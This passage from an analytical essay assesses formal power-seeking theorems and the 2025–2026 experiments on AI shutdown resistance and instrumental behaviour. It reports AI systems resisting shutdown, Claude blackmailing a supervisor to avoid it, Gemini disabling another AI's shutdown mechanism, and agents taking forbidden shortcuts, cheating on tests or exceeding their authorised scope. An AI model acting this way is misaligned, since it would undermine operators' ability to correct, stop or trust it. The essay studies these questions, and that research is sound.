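The theorems support the possibility claim for anyone who still doubted it, though Russell's example does so more simply. They give less support to the mechanism claim. None of the critics Turner and colleagues cite seems to have argued that the number of available outcomes could never affect what a system learns, so there may be no belief for a minimal model to overturn. The theorems also don't model training, so the example of the robot that learns to choose the blue door because more rooms lie behind it is a better how-possibly explanation of the mechanism. Like Trivers's list of conditions, the example suggests what to look for, such as training tasks in which a system has to act before it knows what it will need.

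Casini thinks that some minimal models can also explain real events. His example is a computer model of a stock market in which some traders follow a share's underlying value and others follow price trends and the mood of the market. When the second group exceeds a critical size, prices swing violently, and the swings come in clusters, as they do in real markets. The model reproduces several such facts, which Casini takes as support for its explanation. Turner and colleagues had no comparable set of facts about AI systems to reproduce, so the theorems don't provide this kind of support for the mechanism.

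The tendency claim is about what usually happens, and showing that something is possible can't settle that. Someone who was certain that no such tendency could exist should now accept that there would be one if agents chose well and training spread their goals evenly over the rearrangements, but she can still doubt that training spreads them that way.

For the prediction claim, suppose an engineer decides not to test whether a new system will let its operators switch it off, because nobody gave it a survival instinct. Russell's robot and the theorems both show that this is a bad reason to skip the test, but she can't use either to predict the result.

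## Do the results hold when the assumptions are changed?

Grüne-Yanoff thinks one model can be enough to show that something is possible. Robustness analysis relies on several models that make different assumptions.

The biologist Richard Levins recommended this method in 1966, describing truth as the intersection of independent lies. The lies were biologists' many simple models of animal populations, each of which was false in some way. Levins thought that if several models led to the same result despite their different false assumptions, the result probably didn't depend on those assumptions.

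The philosopher Michael Weisberg later set the method out in steps. We find a result that many models share, look for the structure they have in common, and conclude that where the world has that structure, and nothing interferes, we should expect the result. In his main example, a pesticide kills both crop-eating insects and their predators. In a wide range of models, this raises the ratio of pests to predators. The models differ in many details, but in all of them the predators live on the pests. A farmer who knows this is true of her field has a reason to be careful with pesticide, even though none of the models describes her field accurately.

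### Can false models support one another?

Suppose three witnesses identify the same suspect, and each has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three are wrong is under 1 per cent. If two of them only repeat what the first told them, the chance is still one in five. The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober raised this problem for Levins. Modellers often build a new model by adjusting an old one, so its agreement with the old one may add very little evidence.

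Orzack and Sober also pointed out that if we know at least one of the models is true, any result they all share must be true. If all of them are false, it is much less clear why their agreement should be evidence for the result. Sugden similarly worries that comparing models only with each other doesn't justify conclusions about the world.

Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni defend the method by separating two kinds of assumption. Some describe the causes the modeller is interested in, while others only make the mathematics manageable. The models are supposed to share the first kind, so they needn't be independent as wholes, but different mathematical assumptions should lead to different errors. If we replace the mathematical assumptions one after another and still get the result, we have better grounds for thinking that it comes from the causes we meant to study. We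 still need observations to find out whether those causes exist.

Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova reply that modellers rarely manage to replace all their false assumptions, and that the ones they keep may be producing the result. They think robustness analysis is useful for finding what might matter, but much less useful for confirming that it does.

For the power-seeking theorems, we therefore need to know which assumptions researchers have changed and whether we have independent evidence for the ones they have kept.

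### What the theorems vary and what they keep

| Assumption | Versions in the theorems | Does the larger set still win? |
|---|---|---|
| How well the agent chooses | Perfectly, or by any retargetable procedure | Yes |
| How much it discounts the future | Any rate, a high rate, or average reward only | Yes for some comparisons, but the 2021 shutdown result needs average reward |
| Which rewards we start from | Any reward function or distribution, with its permutations | Yes |
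| What rewards attach to | Separate states, kinds of item, or other features | Often, but the size of the majority changes |
| Which goals the agent could have | All permutations, or only those that fit its training | Yes, given Krakovna and Kramar's other assumptions |
| What the agent responds to | Outcomes | Never varied |
| How much each permuted version counts | Equally | Never varied |

The biggest success is in the first row. An agent that seeks the worst outcome survives in Pac-Man as often as one that seeks the best, so the result does not depend on assuming perfect choice. The row on what the agent responds to needs a qualification. Turner and Tadepalli's definition of retargetability also covers procedures that ignore outcomes, but their argument that larger sets are favoured uses procedures that depend only on the expected utilities of the options.

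None of the papers in this family varies the assumption that all permutations of the agents' goals count equally, although a moderate bias in training was enough to reverse the Pac-Man majority. Equal counting is therefore part of the structure that produces the result. Following Weisberg's steps, we could conclude that if agents choose by outcomes and their goals are spread evenly over the permutations, at least as many will favour the larger set as the smaller one. We have evidence that some trained systems meet the first condition, but no comparable evidence for the second.

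The papers also have the weakness Orzack and Sober described, because each one adapts its predecessor. Models with a different origin would provide better evidence.

### Taking resources from a region

The oldest of these models comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI announced it in *New paper* (2015), six years before Turner and colleagues published theirs. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divide the universe into regions. An agent values each region by that region's final state, adds up these values, and chooses the plan with the highest total. The agent can also move resources between regions.

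The main results concern the *cheap lunch*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares's term for a way of using a region that returns everything the agent put in and at some point produces more. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually return the energy it took to make them. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) restates the three theorems. An agent that is indifferent to a region loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch there, provided this doesn't use up resources it needs elsewhere. If the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere, all its best plans take resources from the region. An agent that cares about the region will also take resources from it if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

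They illustrate this with a "Bit Universe". Each region contains bits, and the agent wants bits to be 1s. It gains a unit of energy by turning a 1 into a useless X, and uses a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose there are two regions, each starting with two 1s and two 0s, and people live in one of them. A 1 is worth 1 point in the human region and 3 points in the other. The agent turns both 1s in the human region into Xs, losing 2 points, and uses the energy to turn both 0s in the other region into 1s, gaining 6.

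This model has one agent with one set of values and doesn't count permuted goals, so its agreement with the later theorems can't come from counting such goals equally. Its result depends instead on the weights on the two regions. If a 1 is worth 3 points in the human region and 1 point in the other, the agent moves energy to the people. Thorstad observes that designers would presumably set these weights, and that nothing in the model suggests they would set the human region's weight low.

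Benson-Tilsen and Soares think people would be in danger even if the agent put a high weight on the region, because the agent pushes the region to an extreme and human preferences are complicated. People may not want to live in a region full of 1s. Thorstad agrees that this concern matters but says the theorems don't support it. He is right, since only the agent in the model has preferences.

He also suggests changes to the agent that would weaken the result, such as limiting how much utility it can gain or making it averse to risk. Another change is to multiply the value of each action by the probability that people would judge it not morally catastrophic. An action worth 100 with a 1 per cent chance of being judged acceptable in this sense would then score 1, and one worth 5 with a 99 per cent chance would score 4.95. It may be hard to build an agent that estimates these probabilities honestly,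 but the model doesn't show this.

### Power as a larger set of lotteries

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses a more general model. Tarsney drops the assumption that rewards add up over time and considers an agent moving through a decision tree, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance. Each plan the agent could follow leads to a *lottery*, a set of final outcomes with a probability for each. On his definition, an agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries.

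In the simplest comparison, one position offers every lottery that another does, and some more. An agent that maximises expected utility can't do worse in the position with more lotteries, because it can still pick what it would have picked in the other. This holds whatever its goal is, so we don't need to know how often each goal occurs.

The Pac-Man example shows how much this result covers. In the original version, going right gives him two fruits but rules out the ghost. Suppose instead that he can walk back from the right-hand corridor to the ghost, with no penalty for delay. Going right is then at least as good as going left under all six assignments, and no bias in training could change that. But under the two assignments where he likes death best, he loses nothing by going right only because he can still come back and die. In those cases he has a reason to put off an irreversible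 choice, but this doesn't give him a reason to survive.

Tarsney suggests that survival usually adds options in this way, because an agent that stays alive can do nothing, with roughly the same result as if it had died. He admits that this idealises a little. A computer that stays on and does nothing still uses electricity, and some goals may be about the computer being off.

Money, energy and computing power may improve an agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is. If they do, every agent that prefers some outcomes to others will strictly prefer to have them, and will accept some risk to get them. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and extra computers would raise an agent's chance of success from 60 to 90 per cent. The agent should try to get them if the risk of losing everything in the attempt is less than one in three.

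Tarsney notes that real choices rarely work like this, because most actions rule out something that another action allows. To compare sets that don't overlap, he relabels the outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do. If one set contains a relabelled copy of the other, an agent with a randomly generated goal is at least as likely to choose the larger set. This result requires every permutation of a goal to be equally likely. Tarsney names Turner and colleagues as his closest precedent, so the two models don't provide independent evidence on this point.

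He also proves that some choices can't be ranked by power. For example, suppose there are four outcomes and an agent can have one of two powers. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the other three with a chance of one in six each. The table shows the expected utility of each power for two agents.

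| Agent | Rule one outcome out | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easily pleased agent wants to avoid its one bad outcome, and a hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of its one good outcome. Permuting the utilities doesn't turn one kind into the other. So even if we count all the permutations of a goal equally, we can't tell which power an unknown agent would choose unless we know which kind of agent it is likely to be.

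Tarsney makes an exception for near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Both agents in the table would want it, and so would almost any other expected-utility maximiser, unless it already expected a very good result or stood to lose too much by trying. If future AI systems instead face many powerful rivals, and seeking power is risky and closes off other options, he thinks convergence on power may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

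An agent with absolute power in this sense needn't have taken any from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that each could get any topping by asking for it, which gives each of them absolute power over the order. When agents want different things and won't give way, he expects one agent's power to come at least partly at others' expense, but he leaves others to work out when an agent's search for power would disempower someone else.

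### Random desires and later choices

Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent and perfectly rational agent whose desires we select at random from all possible desires, and asks what she is likely to choose. He counts an action as convergent if she is more likely to choose it than if all the available actions were equally likely. With ten actions, the chance must be above 10 per cent.

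He finds three biases. Sia tends to choose actions that leave less to chance, that preserve her present desires, and that give her more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources, the other items on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the bias towards preserving desires in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

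Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what would help an agent from what it would pursue. If Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, a better brain might be useful, but building it would delay the milk.

The biases can also work against each other. Suppose Sia has ten actions. Nine each lead to one certain outcome, and the tenth lets her choose later between two. If we draw the value of every outcome at random between 0 and 1, the tenth action is best about 18 per cent of the time, compared with an equal share of 10 per cent. If the tenth action has only an even chance of giving her that choice, and otherwise leads to a further outcome she can't control, it is best only about 6 per cent of the time. But with one certain alternative instead of nine, the same gamble would be best 58 per cent of the time. So we can't say in general whether she would take a risk to keep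 her options open.

A critic of a draft of Gallow's paper argued that he had asked the wrong question about technology. Suppose that nine of Sia's ten possible plans begin with improving her technology. Even if any one plan is as likely to beat any other as to lose to it, there is a 90 per cent chance that her best plan begins that way. In comments published in *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow agrees that Sia is somewhat biased towards an early action that allows more plans. But such plans may also leave more to chance, which she is biased against, and he says he has no idea which bias will be stronger in a particular decision. He thinks critics would do better to question how he spreads probability over her desires, and he asks them what distribution they would use.

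### Which results agree?

| Model | What agents tend to favour | Does it need evenly spread goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Actions that lead to more outcomes | Yes |
| Turner and Tadepalli | The larger of two sets of outcomes | Yes |
| Krakovna and Kramar | Avoiding shutdown in a new situation | Yes |
| Gallow | Less chance, unchanged desires, more later choices | Yes |
| Tarsney, relabelled options | The larger set of lotteries | Yes |
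| Tarsney, one set inside the other | The larger set of lotteries | No |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Resources that more than pay for themselves | No, but it needs suitable weights on regions |

The models' results agree most closely on the value of keeping options open, and two of the models support a version of that result without assuming that goals are evenly distributed. In both, the agent gains something and gives up little or nothing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reason that resources can only add to what an agent can do, and Tarsney reasons that an agent with a larger set of options can still pick anything from the smaller set.

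The results differ on resources and survival. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect agents to take resources because they consider cases in which doing so benefits the agents overall. Gallow doesn't find a bias towards resources because Sia may have to give up something she wants more to get them. He and Tarsney differ similarly over survival. Sia has no reason to die if she can survive and still bring about everything her death would have brought about, but she may prefer either survival or death if they lead to different outcomes.

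The result that holds most widely is that agents have no reason to refuse useful options when taking them means giving up nothing they value. To conclude that agents tend to avoid shutdown, we have to assume that they give up nothing they value by staying on, or else count the outcomes available if they stay on and if they shut down.

### Ten ways to die

Thorstad designed Dreamland, a network of harmless states, to test the counting. Suppose a 100-state Dreamland replaces the terminal state in the eight-state environment, exactly one state in the whole environment has a reward of 1, and the agent maximises average reward. Dreamland is then best in 100 cases, the rooms are best in four, and the other three are ties.

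Thorstad uses this to ask whether the danger is *durable*, meaning hard to fix. Defenders of the theorems must either accept Dreamland as a fix or stop relying on the number of states.

We can do the same to Pac-Man without adding anything to the game. Suppose he can let any of ten differently coloured ghosts catch him, and we describe these as ten different deaths. Ten of the twelve outcomes are now deaths. If we assign the outcomes twelve different numbers, a death gets the highest number in five-sixths of the possible assignments, so five-sixths favour dying, compared with a third before. The table shows how this share changes as we divide the outcomes differently.

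| Deaths we distinguish | Fruits we distinguish | Assignments that favour dying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 2 | 5/6 |
| 10 | 100 | 1/11 |

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem is correct in every row. In the third row, the ten deaths contain five separate copies of the pair of fruits, so the theorem guarantees a majority of at least five to one for dying. The claim that larger sets win still holds after the change, but the claim that agents tend to survive does not.

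Someone could accept the first half of Thorstad's dilemma and build Dreamland, which Thorstad stipulates is harmless and which agents never leave. But an agent that wants to count sheep forever needs a working computer, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching the computer off. This is a good objection to Dreamland as a safety measure, but it relies on Omohundro's kind of reasoning about one particular goal and doesn't defend the counting argument.

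A better defence of the count is that outcomes should count separately only if the agent can choose among them. If chance determines the ghost's colour, going left offers Pac-Man one lottery over ten deaths. With values drawn at random between 0 and 1, that lottery beats both fruits only about 26 per cent of the time, less often than a single certain death would. This fits Tarsney's view that a destroyed agent has only one option left, which is to do nothing.

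The defence works against someone who merely describes one shutdown in more detail, but not against Dreamland, where the agent keeps making choices. It also fails if the agent can choose what state the world is in when it shuts down. A robot that can arrange a workshop in a hundred ways before switching itself off has a hundred outcomes that include shutdown. Staying on may still lead to more outcomes, but shutdown is no longer just one state.

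### Rewards that depend on features

Turner has a more promising reply, based on how people specify objectives. In an environment with a trillion states, nobody can give each state its own reward. Developers instead reward features they can observe, such as dots eaten or touchdowns scored. If reward depends only on features, we should permute the feature weights rather than the individual states.

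He gives an example with two end states on the left and three on the right. If each state has its own reward, his theorem guarantees only that at least half of the permuted versions of the reward function favour going right. Both states on the left are triangles, and those on the right include a circle and a star. If reward depends only on shape, there are three weights to permute, one for each shape, and at least two-thirds of the versions favour going right.

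The same step deals with the coloured ghosts. If all ten deaths count as "dead", we again assign three values, to death, the cherry and the apple, and four of the six assignments favour survival. Likewise, a reward function that ignores the differences between sheep would reduce Dreamland to one or two features.

This is an improvement because it gives a principled reason for grouping some states together, but it doesn't guarantee a majority for survival. If the only features are "alive" and "dead", the count is tied, and Turner himself says that grouping can eliminate a thousand-to-one majority.

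The signs of the weights matter too, as they did for the items in Montezuma's Revenge. Turner considers an agent trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II, with a reward that depends on the resources it holds at the end. He expects it to gather any resource with a positive weight, but to throw its resources away if all the weights are negative. Permuting a list of negative weights never makes one of them positive, so we can't use the count to predict how often agents will gather resources until we know which weights developers use.

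Changing what utility depends on can even remove the tendency. Suppose an agent chooses up or down ten times, and choosing down the first time kills it, after which its choices have no effect. If its utility can depend on everything it does and sees, 512 of the 1,024 possible sequences begin with death and 512 with survival, so there is no majority for survival. If its utility depends only on what it sees, there is just one sequence for death, because a dead agent always sees the same thing. There are 512 sequences for life, provided that every choice a living agent makes leads it to see something different. The environment and the agent's abilities are the same in both cases.

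Turner therefore accepts that assumptions about the form of the goal make a large difference. He also extends his theorem to any limited range of plausible objectives, provided that permuting an objective that favours the smaller set gives another plausible objective. He thinks people's ways of specifying goals are flexible enough to meet this condition where it matters. Swapping the weights on iron and coal in a mining game may give another plausible objective, but it is much harder to believe that swapping the weights on "task finished" and "operator injured" would.

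### What robustness supports

The possibility claim holds under almost every change of assumptions, because it requires only one agent with a suitable goal. Gallow proves a more general result about single decisions. For any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires would make the first more rational, and infinitely many others would make the second more rational. An agent could therefore avoid shutdown without having a drive for power, or could welcome shutdown.

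Robustness gives the mechanism claim little support, since none of these models shows how gradient descent would come to favour an action because it leads to more outcomes. Krakovna and Kramar come closest, but they use training only to rule out some goals and then choose at random among the rest. The result about options that can be kept without sacrifice suggests a possible mechanism. If a system often loses reward in training because it gave up such options, training could well teach it to keep them.

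The tendency claim holds when we change how well agents choose, but not when we change how we weight their goals or divide up outcomes. Agreement between Turner, Tarsney and Gallow adds less support than it seems to, because all three treat an unknown goal as equally likely to favour any outcome when they compare options that don't overlap. Tarsney says he hasn't argued that real AI systems' goals will be anything like random. He also points out that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be enough to worry about. A defender of the theorems therefore doesn't need an overwhelming majority, but does need some reason to think that the share of systems that seek power is anywhere near the share of permutations that favour it.

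Tarsney's exception is the most useful result for the prediction claim. If we knew that a system chose like an expected-utility maximiser, and that it could gain almost complete control while giving up little and risking little, we could predict a good deal about its behaviour without knowing its goals. Tarsney acknowledges that even such a system might have a strong aversion to seeking power. Most decisions are also less extreme. A company that gives its coding assistant a choice between a faster computer and access to more files can't use any of these models to predict which it will choose, because that depends on the assistant's goals.

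## What have trained systems been seen to do, and does it test the theorems?

Since 2025, researchers have tested what language systems do when someone is about to switch them off, so we no longer have to rely on models alone. The best-known test comes from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran it on thirteen systems, as Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. They gave each system a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned it that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. A system counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

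Sugden's patterns of explanation and abduction require an observed regularity of this kind, which was missing in 2021. But this one has at least four possible causes. The systems may have favoured staying on because it left more outcomes open, which is the mechanism the theorems suggest. They may have had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. They may have been imitating the machines in their training text. Finally, developers may have rewarded them so often for finishing tasks that they tried to finish this one too.

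### Which instruction comes first?

Palisade also told the systems to let themselves be shut down. Resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When the researchers added that this applied even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent only when they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

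Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| "You may get a shutdown message, and must comply" | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
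| The same, but shutdown means being wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the maths is finished | 100% |

The 7 per cent overstates Gemini's resistance, because the researchers counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance. Gemini was often trying to hand in its answers early. In the second version, whenever it failed to comply, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its work. The clearer instructions also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini, across 500 trials each.

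Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive does. This explanation is convincing for the three systems DeepMind tested. DeepMind didn't test Grok 4, which kept resisting through two rounds of clarification and is the hardest case to explain this way.

In the comments on the post, a reader and one of the researchers disagreed about what the result means for instrumental convergence. The reader argued that the systems had followed exactly the reasoning people worry about, that being switched off would stop them from achieving their goal, and had merely given more weight to explicit instructions. The researcher distinguished a narrow form of convergence, in which a system resists because shutdown would interrupt its current task, from a general form, in which training has made it inclined to preserve itself whatever it is doing. He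 thought the narrow form was enough to explain the results.

They could both be right, because the narrow form requires only one goal and one obstacle, as in Omohundro's example of the chess robot, but with maths as the task. The theorems are about how many goals favour staying on, and none of these experiments varied the number of things a system could do by staying on.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to the theorems. If Gemini had goals spread over many possible outcomes, it would still have a reason to stay on after finishing the maths, because it could still reach all the other outcomes. Yet it shut down every time. This is some evidence against a general habit of keeping options open, or at least against one strong enough to outweigh an instruction. It is not evidence against the theorems, because they leave out ties, and an agent that cared only about the maths would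 be indifferent between shutting down afterwards and staying on.

### Blackmail, loyalty and familiar stories

Anthropic's agentic-misalignment study is more dramatic. In one experiment, Thorstad explains, researchers gave Claude 4 access to invented emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

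The threat would have helped Claude pursue almost any goal that required it to stay on. But a secret affair, a deadline and a machine about to be switched off also make a familiar plot, and a system trained on human writing might continue it the way such stories usually go. A single blackmail threat fits either explanation, so we need to know what happens when the details change.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, tried this on a large scale at the UK AI Security Institute. They built eleven workplace scenarios, some adapted from Anthropic's, and collected 628,653 samples from 23 systems. In each scenario the system had a chance to do something its users wouldn't want, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing it. They independently varied twelve features of the scenarios. Six were strategic features, such as whether anyone would check the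 system's actions, which should matter to an agent pursuing a goal. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material and general instructions about how to behave.

The two groups of features explained the systems' behaviour about equally well, and strategic features mattered no more in more capable systems than in less capable ones. Giving a system a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with the company's, had some of the largest effects. Whether the forbidden action would work had only a small effect, which is surprising if the systems were choosing by outcomes, because an action that won't work can't help with any goal. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the systems were responding more to what stood out in the story than to consequences. They add that their scenarios often mentioned the action's chance of success only briefly but described conflicts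 and threats over several paragraphs.

They also identify a problem that affects much of this research. Their first scenarios typically produced no misbehaviour, so they revised the scenarios until some appeared. Suppose a researcher writes twenty versions of a story in which an AI system faces replacement, and only the last produces blackmail. If she removes the threat of replacement from that version, the blackmail will probably become rarer. But removing almost any other detail might have had the same effect, because she chose the one version whose details happened to combine to produce blackmail. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing their revisions on random combinations of features, but they had still adjusted the scenarios to produce bad behaviour.

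*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that changes the system's role but not the facts. The system first plays the software in use, which faces termination, and then the candidate to replace it, with the same performance figures each time. It shows the bias if it recommends keeping the current software in the first role and replacing it in the second. This happened most when the candidate was less than 2 per cent better. An honest comparison of the figures would give the same answer in both roles, so it can't explain the bias. The test doesn't rule out role-playing, though, because a person asked to speak for each side in turn might also favour whichever side she was on.

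Imitation may explain some of the language of self-preservation too. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports that longer prompts with more context increased such language in ten of twelve systems, and attributes this to the amount of human writing in which people plead for their lives. However, it measured only what the systems wrote, not what they did.

The result that is hardest to reconcile with the theorems involves systems protecting one another. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled another AI system's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when their earlier interactions had gone well. Keeping another system running might occasionally help an agent achieve its own goals, but it doesn't generally give the agent more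 options. Loyalty learned from human writing seems at least as good an explanation. In separate experiments, a Google DeepMind team found that scheming almost disappeared when prompts didn't stress the goal's importance. Such prompts can't explain the loyalty if Dawn Song, one of the researchers behind the first experiments, is right that her team didn't use them.

### Shortcuts at work

Two studies from 2026 put systems in more ordinary situations. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten systems seven office tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running when its budget was about to run out. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits without approval. The systems took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini systems accounted for about two-thirds of these, while Claude Opus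 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

The designers changed one feature at a time, which gives us a better idea of the cause. There were 210 attempts at each version.

| Version | Shortcuts taken |
|---|---|
| Forbidden shortcut, official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, with success described as critical | 4 |
| Vague policy about the shortcut | 14 |
| Permitted and useful shortcut | 17 |
| Permitted but useless shortcut | 1 |
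| Forbidden shortcut, official procedure fails | 37 |

Telling the systems that success was critical made no difference, but making the shortcut necessary increased its use about ninefold. When the shortcut was allowed but useless, they almost never took it. Usefulness clearly mattered here, although it had little effect in the UK experiments. One likely reason for the difference is that a system working on a computer soon gets feedback on whether the official procedure works, whereas the UK scenarios sometimes indicated only in a passing remark whether the system's action would succeed.

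This is good evidence that some trained systems choose partly by results, which is one of the theorems' conditions. But the systems took credits because their task needed them, not because credits would be useful for many other things. In 74 of the 83 cases that a review of the records confirmed, they had tried the official procedure first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that such behaviour doesn't confirm the instrumental convergence thesis.

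Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, had seven systems maintain a Linux computer and looked for unnecessary power-seeking, such as obtaining more access than the work required. An automated judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks (1.8 per cent), and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags. After correction, the rates for individual systems ranged from zero to 5.6 per cent.

If systems cared about staying on, we might expect a threat of termination to make them seek more power. In one version, Azarm and colleagues told the systems they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70 per cent of the tests. The judge flagged 7 tasks out of 700 with the threat and 14 out of 700 without it. When the instructions also said that someone would check for cheating, the judge flagged 15 tasks with the threat and 15 without it. These numbers are too small to show that the threat reduced power-seeking,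 but there is no sign that the threat increased it.

The threat did affect Claude Opus 4.6 in another way. When its pass rate was just under 70 per cent, it often went back to repair earlier tasks, and wrote openly that it was trying to get above the threshold. An agent that wants to stay in service can do so by being useful. The shutdown theorems group this with disabling the switch, along with many other outcomes.

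Some of the flagged actions weren't strategic. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate partly because it invented instructions for later tasks from their names and started work on them. GPT-5.2 refused a genuine emergency order to stop in about 40 per cent of runs, and Opus in 60 to 70 per cent, because they doubted that the message was authentic. Developers have good reason to train systems to be suspicious of impostors, and here that suspicion led to behaviour that looks like resistance to shutdown.

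### Does reinforcement learning make it worse?

If training for reward teaches systems to keep their options open, the behaviour should become more common during that training. In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues published InstrumentalEval, a set of test questions, to find out whether reinforcement learning makes language systems more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Comparing two finished systems can't answer this question, because they usually differ in data, size and developer as well as training method.

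In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) avoided this difficulty by following one system, OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers have released copies saved at different points in its training. The researchers put the same 76 questions to sixteen copies. An automated judge decided whether each answer contained reasoning such as a plan to evade shutdown or hide unwanted behaviour.

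| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After learning which of two answers is preferred | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Early in reinforcement learning (step 200) | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 5–20% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a computer could check, such as solutions to maths problems. The system gave fewer worrying answers after this training than before it. In a larger version of OLMo, the rate of worrying answers also fell, from 35.5 per cent at the first stage to 22.4 per cent at the last.

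The exact path is uncertain for two reasons. A second automated judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of the answers at the peak, compared with 88 per cent at the end. The researchers also cut every response off at a fixed length. If the later copies used more of that length for reasoning, some may have been cut off before they reached a plan, which would make the measured final rate too low.

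Even if the fall is real, it doesn't count against the theorems or the mechanism, because a system solving a maths problem usually loses no reward by closing off options. A system that learned to manage a business over many months would be a better test. The study does count against the simpler belief that any reinforcement learning steadily pushes a system towards seeking power.

Instructions can also have a much larger effect than any stage of this training. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) reports that, with the same network settings, Qwen3-30B Instruct showed instrumental behaviour in 81.7 per cent of answers on the same benchmark when a short added text encouraged it, and in 2.8 per cent when one discouraged it. A benchmark result that suggests a system is power-seeking may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the system.

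Rewards for finishing tasks remain a plausible cause of much of the rest. In Azarm and colleagues' tests, the two GPT-5 systems scored higher for cheating on the tests of their work than for seeking power. During 2026, agents from several developers also exceeded their authorised scope in real incidents. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated one of these incidents that August and judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their evaluation was scored. An agent focused on its score can do serious damage, but that focus doesn't show that it values having many outcomes open.

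### Why one system is a single draw

Suppose a developer trains one Pac-Man agent with a reward of 10 for the cherry, and it avoids the ghost. This fits the theorem, under which four of the six reward assignments in the table favour survival. If she had given 10 to death and the agent had gone left, that would also have fitted, because two of the six assignments lead to that result. The theorem is about all six assignments, and her agent was trained on only one of them.

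Google DeepMind's thousand trials measure very precisely what Gemini 2.5 Pro does in that test. Running more trials on the same agent wouldn't show how common that behavior is among the agents that training could produce.

Testing many companies' systems is better, but not enough. Palisade's thirteen systems had learned from much of the same writing, and developers had rewarded most of them for similar things, such as correct answers and helpful behaviour. As far as anyone knows, no developer gave the highest reward for shutting down or for leaving the task half done, but the theorems give such goals the same weight as any other. The thirteen systems therefore come from a small and unusual part of the orbit, and even if all of them had resisted, we would learn little about the whole orbit.

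Such a survey could still support the tendency claim, which is about the rewards that developers actually use. If most commercial systems resisted shutdown in a wide range of ordinary situations, that would be a tendency whether or not the theorems explained it. The evidence from 2026 counts against such a tendency in ordinary office and maintenance work, where the rates are low. Neither study gave any system a chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is the situation where, according to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, convergence should be most predictive.

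Even a system drawn at random from the orbit would be weak evidence by itself. Suppose it is equally likely that 50 or 80 per cent of an orbit leads to agents that avoid shutdown. If we draw one agent and it avoids shutdown, the chance that the true figure is 80 per cent rises only from 50 to 62 per cent.

We can test whether a real training procedure meets the theorems' conditions, but this requires training systems with many different rewards.

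### Permuting the rewards and training again

The experiment could start with a simulated robot in a building. In training, it can end up in the kitchen, the library or the workshop, or in a dock that switches it off for good. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 to these four places. The researchers train 50 robots with each assignment, 1,200 in all. They use the same network design, learning algorithm and amount of training for every robot, and change only the rewards and the random starting settings.

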